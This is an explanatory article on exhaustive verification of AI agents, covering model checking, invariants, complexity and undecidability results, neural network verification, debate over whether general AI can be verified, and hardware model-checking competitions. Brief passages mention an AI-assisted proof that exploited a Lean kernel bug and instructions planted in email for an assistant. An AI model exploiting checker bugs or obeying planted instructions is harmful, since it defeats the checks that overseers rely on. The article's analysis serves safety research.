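# How far exhaustive verification can scale as AI agents grow more complex

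## What exhaustive verification is, and what makes an agent hard to verify

Exhaustive verification means establishing that a system meets a stated requirement in every case a model of the system allows. Engineers use it on microprocessors, communication protocols, device drivers and other systems where a rare error is expensive. There are two main ways to do it. In model checking, a program searches all the configurations the modelled system can reach for one that breaks the requirement. In theorem proving, a person or an AI writes a logical proof that no such configuration exists, and a small program checks each step.

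In *Model Checking*, Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009) trace theorem proving, the older method, to the 1960s. They recall that handwritten proofs worked for small programs but became too hard to construct for large ones. To avoid writing proofs at all, Clarke and Emerson in the United States and Sifakis independently in France introduced model checking in the early 1980s.

Both methods differ from testing, which runs the real system on a sample of inputs and shows how it behaved on those. Verification proves that a property holds for all inputs, but the proof applies to a mathematical description of the system.

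An agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses what to do next. A warehouse robot is one, and so is a language model that operates a browser and an email account.

### Models, states and specifications

One example is a warehouse where robots carry goods across a ten-by-ten grid of cells, and two robots must never share a cell. A state of this system is a complete configuration, which here means the cell each robot occupies. The model consists of the possible states, the allowed starting states, and the steps from one state to the next. Here, the robots start in different cells, and a central controller moves one robot at a time, always to an empty neighbouring cell.

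The specification states precisely what the system must or must not do, for example that no reachable state has two robots in one cell. A state is reachable if some series of permitted steps leads to it from a starting state. A counterexample is a series of such steps that ends in a violation. *Property Checking Without Inductive Invariants* (2016) defines this in symbols. Let I be a formula that is true of the starting states, T a formula that is true of two states when one step leads from the first to the second, and P the property being checked. A counterexample is a sequence s₀, …, sₙ in which I(s₀) is true, T(sᵢ, sᵢ₊₁) is true for every step, and P is true of every state except the last.

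The collision rule is a safety property, which requires that something bad never happens. A controller that never moves any robot satisfies it. To rule out that controller, the specification also needs a liveness property, which requires that something good eventually happens, for instance that every robot reaches its target shelf. A counterexample to a liveness property is an endless run, which in a finite model can be a path that enters a loop and stays there.

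Exhaustive verification checks every behaviour of a model of the system. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) states that the guarantee covers every possible execution "provided that the actual execution of the system respects its model". Suppose the model moves robots one at a time, but the real controller sends commands by radio and two robots sometimes move at once. Two robots on either side of an empty cell could then both enter it and collide. Even a flawless verification of the model would miss this collision, because the model doesn't include simultaneous moves.

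How closely a model can match a system depends on the kind of system. In his part of the 2009 lecture, Sifakis wrote that exact models of chip designs are relatively straightforward to build, because engineers can derive them from the design files as Boolean equations. He described software as harder to model, and wrote that nobody yet knew how to build faithful models, at the same level of detail, of software together with the hardware it runs on, including timing, memory and energy.

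### Searching the warehouse

The simplest model checker keeps a list of the states it has found. It starts with the robots' initial placement, works out every state that one step can produce, and adds the new ones to the list. It then does the same for each new state until it finds no more. It checks each state against the specification as it goes. If it finds a collision, it traces the steps back to the start and prints them as a counterexample, which programmers find very useful for debugging.

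One robot has 100 possible positions. Two robots have 100 × 100 = 10,000 combinations of positions, and 100 of these are collisions. A search would reach the other 9,900, find no step from any of them into a collision, and stop, having shown that the property holds for two robots.

Three robots have a million combined states, roughly the number that Clarke and colleagues considered manageable by simply listing them. Ten robots have 10²⁰. About 6 × 10¹⁹ of those are collision-free and reachable, and a computer examining a billion per second would need about 2,000 years to visit them all. This growth is called state explosion, in which n components with m states each can have mⁿ combined states. In practice, it can become a problem with only a few components. *The changing role of finite-state model checking*, a 2026 essay, gives the example of a distributed computer system that a checker can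 handle with three machines but not with five.

Better algorithms represent large sets of similar states with a single formula, so the number of states alone does not determine whether a system can be verified exhaustively. Such methods had handled more than 10²⁰ states on some regular designs by the time of the 2009 lecture.

### Proving the same thing without a search

An invariant is a condition that holds at the start and that every step of the system preserves. In the warehouse, one invariant is "all robots are in different cells". It holds at the start by assumption. If it holds at some moment and the controller moves one robot, the others stay where they are and the moving robot enters an empty cell, so all robots are still in different cells. The proof consists of two proof obligations, which are logical statements that must both be true for the verification to succeed. Neither depends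 on the number of robots, so the same proof works for two robots or ninety.

The proof is rarely this easy. Suppose a robot instead reserves a neighbouring cell first and enters it later without looking again. If robot A stands in a cell that robot B has reserved, all robots can be in different cells and B's next step will still cause a collision, so the old condition is no longer preserved by every step. A sensible controller never lets this state arise, but the proof has to show that. A stronger condition works: no cell has more than one robot occupying or reserving it. If the controller grants reservations only for cells that no robot occupies or has reserved, every step preserves this condition, and the collision rule follows from it.

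Finding the stronger condition took thought, but checking it was routine. Computer scientists use the term "certificate" for an object like this, which shows that a property holds and is easier to check than to find. Finding invariants is a large part of the labour of verification, and the *CIll* method assigns it to language models (*CIll*, 2026).

A verification method is sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if it settles every case given enough time. Exhaustive search of a finite model is both, though it may take 2,000 years to finish. If an engineer cuts the search off after 50 steps, any collision it finds is real, but a clean result covers only those 50 steps. Proof by invariant is also sound, but when it fails, the engineer may not know whether the property is false or the right invariant hasn't been found yet.

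### Proofs from an untrusted author

A formal proof spells out every step down to the basic rules of logic, so that a computer can check it. Writing one by hand takes far longer than checking it. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). Lean, the proof system most popular among mathematicians, has a library of 2.5 million lines to which more than 700 people have contributed. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that one of Lean's checkers gets through the whole library in about 100 seconds.

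In such a system, a small program called the proof checker, or kernel, decides whether a proof is valid. It examines every step, so it can check a proof without trusting whoever or whatever wrote it. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers proofs one of the best uses of language models because the checker rejects any nonsense a model produces, and the model has to try again.

In September 2026 Anthropic published a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that dozens of its AI agents had written in 11 days. It runs to 13 million lines of Lean. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who was leading a human project to formalise the theorem, checked the proof without having to read all those lines. He compiled the code himself and ran a separate tool to compare the statement proved with the intended one. He reported in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that both checks succeeded.

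The checker itself must be sound. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it because the proof exploited a programming mistake in the kernel. The proof also passed an outdated version of a second, independent checker. That checker examined the spot the kernel skipped, but it had an unrelated mistake that the proof also exploited, according to de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving a simplified example of the bug.

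Lawrence Paulson, who works on the rival system Isabelle, concluded in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that kernels should contain far less. He would derive complicated features from a few basic axioms outside the kernel, where a mistake cannot produce a contradiction. The Lean developers instead verified a proof checker, which shipped with Lean by October. It has a machine-checked proof of consistency and a translation into a second programming language to guard against compiler errors. When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, mathematicians ran this checker on it (Breitner, *Riemann con leche*, 2026). Breitner, who created the checker with AI help, had not seen any AI agent exploit a kernel bug unless asked to.

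### The trusted base

Even a perfect checker confirms only that the proof establishes the formal statement. The trusted base is everything that must be correct for that proof to apply to the running system: the specification, the model, the tools, the compiler and the hardware. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) lists the trusted base for a collection of security software that AI agents wrote and verified. The proofs cover source code, but the computer runs machine code from an unverified compiler. They also rely on unverified random numbers from the operating system and on specifications that the agents wrote and a human reviewed.

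Mistakes in a specification can be very small. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard shows a short Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. Lean accepts the false version as a well-formed statement, though it would reject any proof of it.

A statement that is true but weaker than its author intended is more dangerous, because it can still be proved. The warehouse rule has this defect once robots can move simultaneously. If two neighbouring robots swap cells in a single step, they don't share a cell before or after it, so the specification holds even though real robots would collide head-on.

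Specifications can also be too long to inspect at a glance. AI agents formalised the classification of finite simple groups in October 2026, and by Buzzard's count, just stating the theorem takes about 5,600 lines of definitions. He had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest definitions carefully.

### Three ways in which an agent grows complex

An agent can have more state and code. If each warehouse robot can also reserve one of four neighbouring cells or none, it has up to 500 states instead of 100, and ten robots have about 10²⁷. Giving each robot a battery gauge with 256 levels raises the total to about 10⁵¹. Under a standard assumption about complexity classes, this growth is unavoidable in the worst case. Engineers try to avoid it with abstraction, which replaces the system with a simpler model that includes all its behaviours, and with assume-guarantee reasoning, which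 verifies each component separately under stated assumptions about the others. It helps that people wrote the controller's rules for reasons, and those reasons often suggest the invariant.

Learned components remove that advantage. Suppose a neural network decides from a camera picture whether the next cell is empty. Training sets its many numerical weights, and no programmer can explain what each one is for. A greyscale picture of only 100 by 100 pixels has more than 10²⁴⁰⁰⁰ possible values, and no one has a formula that separates pictures of empty cells from the rest, so it is unclear even what to prove. *Model checking: the interval way* (2019) points out that a model checker must start from scratch whenever the model changes, so each retraining means repeating the verification.

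The third source of difficulty is an open environment, in which the requirement is hard to state. This can arise without the other two. A ten-line program that must treat job applicants fairly has almost no state, but it has no agreed specification. Conversely, a processor has an enormous number of states, but its designers can write down what each instruction should do. In the warehouse, "never share a cell" is precise, but "never endanger a person" depends on what people do in the aisles and on what counts as danger.

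Sifakis observed that software can check whether a set of requirements contains contradictions, but that specialists do not agree on what it means for the set to be complete or how to make it so. Philipp encountered a mild form of this problem with a messaging program, because no proof obligation could express whether the interface felt smooth. An assistant that reads a person's email and acts on it must follow its owner's instructions, ignore instructions that strangers have planted in messages, and recognise when an ordinary request would do harm. To verify any of these behaviours exhaustively, someone must first define it for every message that could arrive.

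## What theorems say about the cost

Even a precise specification may be impossible to check by any general method. In the 1930s Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. Computer scientists call this question the halting problem, and they call a problem undecidable if, like this one, it has no algorithm that always gives the right answer.

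### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 dissertation that every non-trivial semantic property of programs is undecidable, as the halting problem is. A property is semantic if it depends only on what a program does, not on how its code is written. It is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. "Never sends two robots into one cell" is semantic and non-trivial, so it is undecidable. "Has fewer than 100 lines" is not semantic, and an algorithm can decide it by counting.

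The proof shows that an algorithm for deciding the property would also solve the halting problem. Suppose an algorithm D could decide whether any given program is collision-free. For any program M and input w, let N be a program that runs M on w, ignores the result, and then drives two robots into the same cell. N causes a collision exactly when M halts on w, because otherwise it never issues a command. D could therefore be used to decide whether M halts on w, which no algorithm can do for every M and w, so D cannot exist. The same proof works for any other non-trivial semantic property if N, after running M, imitates a program that differs on that property from a program that does nothing.

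The theorem rules out an algorithm that gives a correct yes or no for every program. It still allows for a tool that sometimes answers "don't know", and for a proof about one particular program. It also assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has finitely many states, so a search would eventually settle any safety property, and the difficulty is how much time and memory the search would take.

### Finite systems with short descriptions

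A model with n bits of state has up to 2ⁿ states, but its description can be short. A model of ten warehouse robots with reservations has about 10²⁷ states, and 90 bits are enough to write down any one of them. Complexity theory measures the time and memory needed to check a model against the length of the model's description.

The class P contains the problems an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning within a fixed power of the input length, such as n³. NP contains the problems whose yes-answers have a certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. PSPACE contains the problems an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Every problem in P is also in NP, and every problem in NP is also in PSPACE. Most theorists believe all three classes differ, but nobody has proved it. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class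 and a fast algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for every problem in the class.

Checking a safety property is PSPACE-complete. It belongs to PSPACE because a search can use less memory by taking more time. To find out whether state t is reachable from state s within 2ᵏ steps, an algorithm can try every possible midpoint, reusing the same memory each time, and check whether each half of the path can be completed within 2ᵏ⁻¹ steps. If each state is n bits long, no shortest path is longer than 2ⁿ steps, so the halving goes n levels deep. The algorithm stores a few states at each level, so roughly n² bits of memory are enough.

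Checking safety is as hard as any problem in PSPACE, because any computation that uses n cells of memory can be turned into a safety check. Each state of the system is the computation's complete memory contents. Each cell's next value depends only on a few neighbouring cells, so a short formula describes a step. A state is bad if the computation has output "yes". The system is safe exactly if the computation never outputs "yes", so a fast safety checker would solve every PSPACE problem fast.

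Many specifications concern order in time, such as "every request eventually gets a response". Engineers write these in a temporal logic, a formal language with operators like "always" and "eventually". To check a formula of linear temporal logic, a model checker first builds an automaton that accepts exactly the runs that violate the formula. It then runs the automaton alongside the system and looks for a loop that both can follow forever. For a formula of length m, the automaton can have on the order of 2ᵐ states. The total work can therefore be proportional to the number of system states times 2ᵐ, which is linear in the state space and exponential in the length of the formula. Most useful formulas are short, so the state space is usually the larger problem, and even a linear-time algorithm is little help when the system has 10²⁷ states.

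### Several agents with partial views

Checking a finite system can still be undecidable when the property is about what agents could achieve. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) has formulas such as "robots 1 and 2 have a strategy that avoids collisions whatever robot 3 does". *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (Dima and Țiplea, 2011) proves that no algorithm can check all such formulas if the agents see only part of the state and remember everything they have seen.

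The proof needs only three agents, two of which form a team with a safety goal. It uses the tree of possible histories to encode the successive memory contents of a computer with unlimited memory. An agent that cannot tell two histories apart must act the same way in both, which forces the team to copy the memory contents correctly from one level of the tree to the next. The team can stay safe forever if and only if the computer never halts.

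The undecidability result concerns whether any strategy exists, including strategies that use unlimited memory. If engineers have already given each robot a finite-state controller, the combined system is finite and a search can determine whether it is safe. Designers can also sometimes make the problem decidable by arranging what each agent observes. *Decidability results for ATL\*, with imperfect information and perfect recall* (Berthon, Maubert and Murano, 2018) proves that this works in cases such as hierarchical observation, where the agents form an order and each sees at least as much as the next.

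### Neural networks

*Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) analyses feed-forward networks, in which data passes once through a series of layers. The networks are made of ReLU units, which compute a weighted sum and replace it with 0 if it is negative. The problem is to decide whether some input within given linear bounds produces an output within given linear bounds. For the warehouse camera, the question could be whether any picture close to a certain picture of an occupied cell gets the label "empty".

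Deciding whether a ReLU network can produce a given output is NP-complete. The hardness proof turns 3SAT, a logic puzzle, into a network. The puzzle's variables are 0 or 1, and every clause, such as "X₁ or X₂ or X₃", must be true. For this clause the network computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃), which is 0 if all three variables are 0, and 1 otherwise. Where a clause negates a variable, the network uses 1 − x instead of x. It adds up the results, so with k clauses an output of k means that all the clauses are true. Network inputs can also be fractions, so extra units compute ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − x) − 0.5 for each variable, which is 0 only if x is 0 or 1. The puzzle has a solution exactly when the network can output k while all these extra outputs are 0. Since 3SAT is NP-complete, a fast network verifier would solve every NP problem fast.

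The difficulty comes from the ReLU units. Each is either active or at zero, and for any fixed pattern of active units the network is linear, so the problem can be solved in polynomial time. But m units have up to 2ᵐ patterns. Deciding whether every input satisfies the specification is coNP-complete. coNP is the class of problems in which a "no" answer has a short proof that is easy to check, and here that proof is a violating input. For networks with smooth units such as the sigmoid, it isn't known whether Bollig's full specification language is decidable. That question is equivalent to an open problem posed by Alfred Tarski about the real numbers with exponentiation.

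A recurrent network reads a sequence and carries an internal state from one item to the next. Bollig shows that, with exact arithmetic, no algorithm can decide for every such network whether it accepts any sequence at all. Real computers store each number in a fixed number of bits. A recurrent network with D internal numbers of k bits each therefore has at most 2ᵏᴰ states, as Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) point out in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*. For a thousand 16-bit numbers, that limit is about 10⁴⁸¹⁶ states.

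Transformers, the networks behind most language models, use attention to combine information from different positions in a text. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies whether some input makes a transformer produce a given output. Most verification tasks include this problem, because a violation is an input that leads to a forbidden output. Bergsträßer and colleagues studied it for transformers in which each position attends to exactly one other. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) covers proving that no allowed input produces a given output. The cost depends on the limits on input length and numerical precision.

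| Input length | Arithmetic | Cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | Unlimited precision, or precision that grows with the logarithm of the length | Undecidable | Sälzer and colleagues |
| Unlimited | Fixed width | Decidable, but NEXPTIME-hard | Sälzer and colleagues |
| Unlimited | Fixed precision, attention to one position | EXPSPACE-complete | Bergsträßer and colleagues |
| At most n | Any computable | NP-complete, measured against n | Sälzer and colleagues |
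| At most n | Finite, two attention layers | coNP-complete to prove that no input produces the output | *Checking Leakage Witnesses* |

NEXPTIME is like NP but with exponentially long certificates, and EXPSPACE allows exponential memory. Theorists have proved, without relying on any unproven assumption, that the hardest problems in both classes have no polynomial-time algorithm.

Bergsträßer and colleagues get their result by building small transformers that check enormous counters. For a transformer whose size is polynomial in N, the shortest input it accepts can be at least 2 to the power 2ᴺ symbols long. For N = 10, that is more than 10³⁰⁸ symbols, and no deployed model takes an input that long. The results for bounded length are more realistic but still discouraging, because the hard cases in *Checking Leakage Witnesses* have only two attention layers, with one head each, and no feed-forward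 layers.

Changing the architecture doesn't obviously help. *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (2025) reports similar results for state space models, an alternative to transformers. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025) shows that transformers with the usual kind of attention can carry out any computation, so Rice's theorem would apply to them. But the proof uses idealised transformers, which scale their attention scores with the logarithm of the input length and do not round them to a fixed precision.

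### A limit on what a better prover can do

A sufficiently good mathematician, human or AI, might avoid a long search by finding an invariant. Complexity theory limits this as well. As before, I describes the starting states, T the steps and P the property. An invariant J proves P if three conditions hold for all states s and s′:

- I(s) implies J(s).
- J(s) and T(s, s′) together imply J(s′).
- J(s) implies P(s).

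A SAT solver, which searches for values that make a logical formula true, can check each condition by looking for an exception to it.

Suppose that every safe system had an invariant of polynomial length. Then "this system is safe" would be equivalent to "there is a short J such that, for all s and s′, the three conditions hold". Problems of this form, with one "there is" followed by one "for all", make up the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. NP is the first level, with only the "there is", and each higher level adds another alternation. Since safety checking is PSPACE-complete, every problem in PSPACE would belong to the second level. All the higher levels lie inside PSPACE, so the hierarchy would collapse to its second level.

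Most complexity theorists think the polynomial hierarchy doesn't collapse. If they are right, some safe systems have no short invariant for even the most intelligent searcher to find. Proofs in a richer logic are sometimes much shorter than invariants, but they don't remove the limit. If every safe system had a certificate of polynomial length that a program could check in polynomial time, PSPACE would equal NP, which theorists also consider very unlikely.

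Whether P equals NP was still an open question in December 2026. If they are equal, an algorithm could efficiently find a short, quickly checkable proof whenever one exists. But PSPACE could still be larger than NP, and then some safe systems would have no short proof. A perfect prover would remove the work of finding proofs, but someone would still have to write down and check the long ones.

### The argument that safe general AI is unverifiable

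Some authors conclude from theorems like these that nobody can verify a general AI. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues as follows:

1. A general AI must be able to compute anything that a computer can compute.
2. Safety is a non-trivial semantic property, so by Rice's theorem no algorithm can decide it for all such systems.
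3. Finite hardware does not solve the problem. Checking one finite configuration is possible but PSPACE-hard in the worst case, and the guarantee must cover every configuration the AI might later have. By a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950, no algorithm can even list all the logical statements that are true in every finite structure.
4. A general AI modifies itself, and no algorithm can decide in advance whether the next modification will preserve safety.
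5. A supervisor capable of checking the AI must be just as general, so it needs a supervisor too, and so on without end.

Gumbau Mezquita concludes that a lasting certificate is possible only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing, and that such a system is no longer general.

The main reply is that Rice's theorem concerns arbitrary programs, while a builder can choose to deploy only programs that come with a proof. Even an AI that can run any program can have provable safety properties. Suppose an AI moves robots on a grid, and a small wrapper passes on its commands one at a time, and only if the target cell is empty. The robots then never share a cell, whatever the AI computes, and the proof does not depend on the AI's internals. Such wrappers do restrict what the AI can do, as Gumbau Mezquita objects, and they can enforce only rules that they can check when the AI acts.

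Melo and colleagues proposed in 2025 to restrict AI to finite machines that always halt. Gumbau Mezquita argues against this using Trakhtenbrot's theorem, which shows that no algorithm can decide every statement about all finite structures. The same reply applies here, because the warehouse invariant proves one such statement, for any number of robots. Gumbau Mezquita also claims that, if P differs from PSPACE, some specifications have no verification procedure faster than exponential. This does not follow, because the assumption rules out only polynomial time, and many running times lie between polynomial and exponential.

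The argument about self-modification has a larger gap. Gumbau Mezquita models self-modification as a rule that assigns a successor to every program. According to the theorem, for certain rules, no algorithm can decide which programs have successors with the same safety status. According to a corollary, this remains impossible even for someone who already knows that the current program is safe. But one rule that meets all the theorem's conditions replaces every program with one that never outputs anything, which the theorem requires to be counted as unsafe. Under this rule, anyone who knows that the current program is safe can predict that its successor won't be. The undecidability here comes entirely from not knowing whether the current program is safe.

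The corollary's conclusion is correct for some other rules. But a builder can choose a rule that installs a successor only if it comes with a proof of safety, and otherwise keeps the current version. If the initial version is safe and the proofs are valid, every later version is safe too. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the theorem does not apply to suitably restricted self-modification, but counts the lost capacity for self-improvement as a drawback. The AI would have to give up any safe modification for which it could not find a proof.

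Proof checkers are a counterexample to the claim that a supervisor must be as general as the system it supervises, because a small kernel can check a proof from a far more capable author. The paper's last main theorem, that some evolving system can evade any bounded verifier, applies to verifiers that check only a system's behaviour on finitely many inputs. The theorem is a good warning about testing, but a proof is about the code itself and can cover infinitely many inputs in a few lines.

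### A verifier that people trust

*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2026) concerns AI as the verifier. It proves that no system can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning at once. The system may answer a question or abstain. It is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, trusted if people assume that it is accurate, and capable of human-level reasoning if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

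For any AI system A, we can construct a program G that takes two inputs, a program P and a record R of A's computation. If R is a valid record of A concluding that P always halts, G runs P on the input (P, R) and then outputs something different from P's output. Otherwise G stops immediately. If A is accurate, G always halts, because it runs only programs that A has correctly judged to halt. But A can never conclude that G always halts. If it did, with R as the record, G's output on (G, R) would have to differ from itself, which is impossible. People who trust A can follow this reasoning and conclude that G always halts, even though A has to abstain.

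Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to whether a program ever enters a harmful state. They also give a version for finite searches. For any size T, there is a graph with a simple reachability question that A cannot answer in much less than T steps, although a human can prove the answer in a few lines.

Humans have an advantage over A in these proofs because they assume that A is accurate, which lets them conclude that G halts. That assumption may be wrong. A could also prove that if A is accurate, then G halts. But if A made the same assumption and announced that G halts, G would call itself forever on the record of that announcement, and the announcement would be false. Retraining A to handle G does not help for long, because the new system has its own version of G.

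These results don't prevent A from verifying a warehouse controller, which would not normally refer to A. Panigrahy and Sharan note that their results are worst-case and that such a system "could still solve a vast number of interesting instances". They suggest, more speculatively, that self-referential problems may arise naturally once systems are general enough. An example is an agent whose code calls the same AI that has to verify it.

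### What the worst case predicts for designed systems

Hardness theorems describe the hardest systems of each size, but they support the prediction that no tool will be sound, complete and fast for every system. Engineers should therefore expect time-outs, answers of "don't know", and rejections of safe programs. Faster computers help little in the hardest cases. If the work doubles with every added bit of state, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more bits.

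The theorems are a much weaker guide to systems that people design. SAT is NP-complete, yet solvers settle many large industrial instances. Designed systems are also likely to have shorter proofs than arbitrary ones, because programmers usually have an argument in mind for why their code is safe. An argument that one person can understand probably has a formal version of manageable length. The hard systems in the PSPACE-hardness proof, by contrast, encode arbitrary computations, and engineers have little reason to build controllers that do this.

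Trained networks are different because nobody designs them around an argument for why they are safe. A particular network may still have a short safety proof, but its builders have much less reason to expect one. They can always refuse to deploy networks without a proof. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, but they might have to give up their most capable systems.

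## How far model checkers get in practice

Engineered systems are usually more regular than the worst cases behind the PSPACE-completeness result, and since the 1980s researchers have found several ways to exploit this regularity.

### Listing fewer states

Explicit model checking, the search in the warehouse example, stores every state it finds, so it often runs out of memory before it runs out of time. Five robots have about nine billion collision-free states, which take about 45 gigabytes to store at five bytes each. Storing the states for six robots takes about 5 terabytes.

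If all the robots run the same program, it doesn't matter which robot is in which cell, so symmetry reduction treats states that differ only in this way as one state. Ten robots can occupy the same ten cells in 10!, or about 3.6 million, arrangements, so the 6 × 10¹⁹ collision-free states shrink to about 1.7 × 10¹³. A computer examining a billion states per second would need about five hours instead of 2,000 years, though storing the states would still take about 100 terabytes. The method fails when the robots differ, for instance if each has its own home shelf or a rank that decides which goes first.

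Partial-order reduction avoids checking every order of independent steps. If ten robots in separate parts of the grid each take one step, the steps can happen in 3.6 million orders, which pass through 1,024 states. All the orders end in the same state, and no step blocks or enables another, so the checker can follow a single order, which passes through only 11 states. The method also needs a rule against postponing a robot's step forever, because a violation might depend on that step. It saves little when robots compete for the same cells, because the order then determines which robot gets in. If the controller logs the order of moves, no two moves are independent.

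These reductions combine well with the methods below. Tools in the Model Checking Contest (2025), an annual competition on models of concurrent systems, used partial-order reduction alongside decision diagrams and SAT solvers.

### Storing sets of states as diagrams

*Symbolic model checking: 10^20 states and beyond* (Burch, Clarke and colleagues, 1990) introduced a way to search without listing individual states. The ten robots also have 10²⁰ combined states. The method stores a whole set of states as a binary decision diagram, a flow chart that tests one bit of the state at a time, always in the same order, and ends in "in the set" or "not in the set". Identical parts are stored only once, so a regular set can have a small diagram even if it contains an enormous number of states.

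The search starts with the diagram of the starting states. One operation combines it with the diagram of the permitted steps to produce a diagram of all states one step away. The checker adds these states to those already found and repeats the operation until it finds no new ones. The number of rounds depends on how many steps away the farthest reachable state is, not on how many states there are.

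The size of a diagram depends heavily on how the model describes a state. Suppose the model lists each robot's cell in turn. After nine positions, the diagram has to distinguish every possible set of nine occupied cells, because the tenth robot must avoid them. There are about 1.9 × 10¹² such sets, so the diagram is far too large to build. If the model instead lists which robot is in each cell, the diagram only has to track which robots have already appeared. That is at most 1,024 possibilities per cell, and a diagram with at most about 1.5 million nodes represents all 6 × 10¹⁹ collision-free states.

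Sometimes no compact description exists. Randal Bryant, who developed these diagrams in the 1980s, proved that they grow exponentially for multiplication, whatever the order of the bits. The intermediate sets in a search can also be much less regular than the final one, so the checker may run out of memory even when the final result is small.

### Searching to a fixed depth

Bounded model checking looks for violations that happen within k steps. It makes a copy of the state variables for each moment and writes one long formula:

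I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ ¬P(sₖ)

The symbol ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". If a SAT solver finds values that make the formula true, those values describe a counterexample. Ten robot positions take 70 bits, so a 50-step search has 3,570 position variables, counting the starting state, no matter how many states are reachable. When the solver finds that a few values conflict, it can rule out many combinations at once.

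Bounded search works well for bugs that need few steps. But if ten robots start along one wall and can collide only after all of them have crossed the grid, which takes 90 moves, a 50-step search misses the collision. *Introducing Certificates to the Hardware Model Checking Competition* (Froleyks, Yu et al., 2025) reports that many companies nevertheless rely on deep bounded searches. A related method, k-induction, can prove safety by showing that k good states in a row are always followed by another good one. It fails if the model allows long runs of good but unreachable states that lead to a bad one.

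### Building an invariant clause by clause

Aaron Bradley's IC3 algorithm, from around 2010, finds invariants without copying the system many times. It maintains a series of sets F₀, F₁, …, Fₖ. F₀ contains the starting states, and each later Fᵢ contains every state reachable within i steps, usually along with many unreachable ones. Apart from F₀, each set is a list of clauses that rule out certain combinations of values. The algorithm works roughly as follows:

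1. A SAT solver looks for a state in Fₖ that violates the property or can do so in one step.
2. If there is one, the solver checks whether any state in the previous set leads to it. If so, the algorithm repeats the check for that earlier state. A chain that goes all the way back to a starting state is a counterexample.
3. If nothing in the previous set leads to the dangerous state, the algorithm adds a clause that excludes it. Before doing so, it removes as many details from the clause as possible, so that the clause excludes similar states too.
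4. When no dangerous states are left, the algorithm adds a new set and copies forward the clauses that still hold after another step. If two neighbouring sets become equal, they are an invariant that proves the property.

In the warehouse with reservations, a dangerous state might have robot A in cell 37, robot B holding a reservation for cell 37, and eight other robots elsewhere. The positions of the other eight are irrelevant, so the algorithm can drop them and exclude a vast number of states with one clause. It still needs separate clauses for every pair of robots and every cell, so an invariant that a person can write in one sentence takes thousands of clauses.

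Su, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The rIC3 Hardware Model Checker*, describe the individual solver queries as simple, usually taking milliseconds. The difficulty is the number of clauses, so IC3 struggles when a design has no invariant that can be written with few of them. For example, stating that an even number of 30 bits are on takes 2²⁹ clauses. If the circuit already computes this on an internal wire, a clause can refer to the wire instead, as some versions of IC3 do. rIC3 works on single bits, which makes it inefficient on arithmetic and unable to handle arrays, the usual way to model memory.

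### Results on hardware

The Hardware Model Checking Competition began in 2007. In 2024 and 2025, each checker had one hour, 16 processor cores and 120 gigabytes of memory per task. The 2024 tasks included safety properties of open-source processors, checks that two circuits behave identically, and translated software problems. The winners' results come from HWMCC (2024) and Preiner, Froleyks and Biere (2025), in *Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025 (13th Edition)*.

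| Year and track | Winner | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, safety, single bits | rIC3 | 248 of 319 (78%) |
| 2024, safety, with arrays | AVR | 200 of 321 (62%) |
| 2025, safety, single bits | rIC3 | 274 of 330 (83%) |
| 2025, liveness, single bits | nuXmv | 220 of 264 (83%) |
| 2025, safety, with arrays | Pono | 165 of 310 (53%) |

Together, the 2025 checkers failed to solve 86 of the 594 single-bit tasks and 171 of the 640 other tasks. The 2025 slides gave no date for the next competition. *Proceedings of the 26th Conference on Formal Methods in Computer-Aided Design* (Dutertre and Könighofer, 2026) lists no competition report, although that conference series hosted the last two competitions.

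Since 2024, checkers in the single-bit safety track have had to provide a certificate with every answer. For an unsafe circuit, the certificate is a counterexample, which a simulator replays. For a safe circuit, it is a second circuit with its own invariant. Five SAT checks and one quick structural check confirm that the second circuit can imitate the first and that its invariant implies the original property.

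Certificates turned out to be practical. Froleyks and colleagues found that checking all of rIC3's certificates in 2024 added 34% to its running time. More than 80% of the certificates for safe circuits were less than twice the size of the circuit. The largest one, from a checker called SuperCAR, had over 7 million gates for a circuit with fewer than 2,000. A smaller certificate may exist for that circuit, but an automatically generated proof can be far larger than the system it covers.

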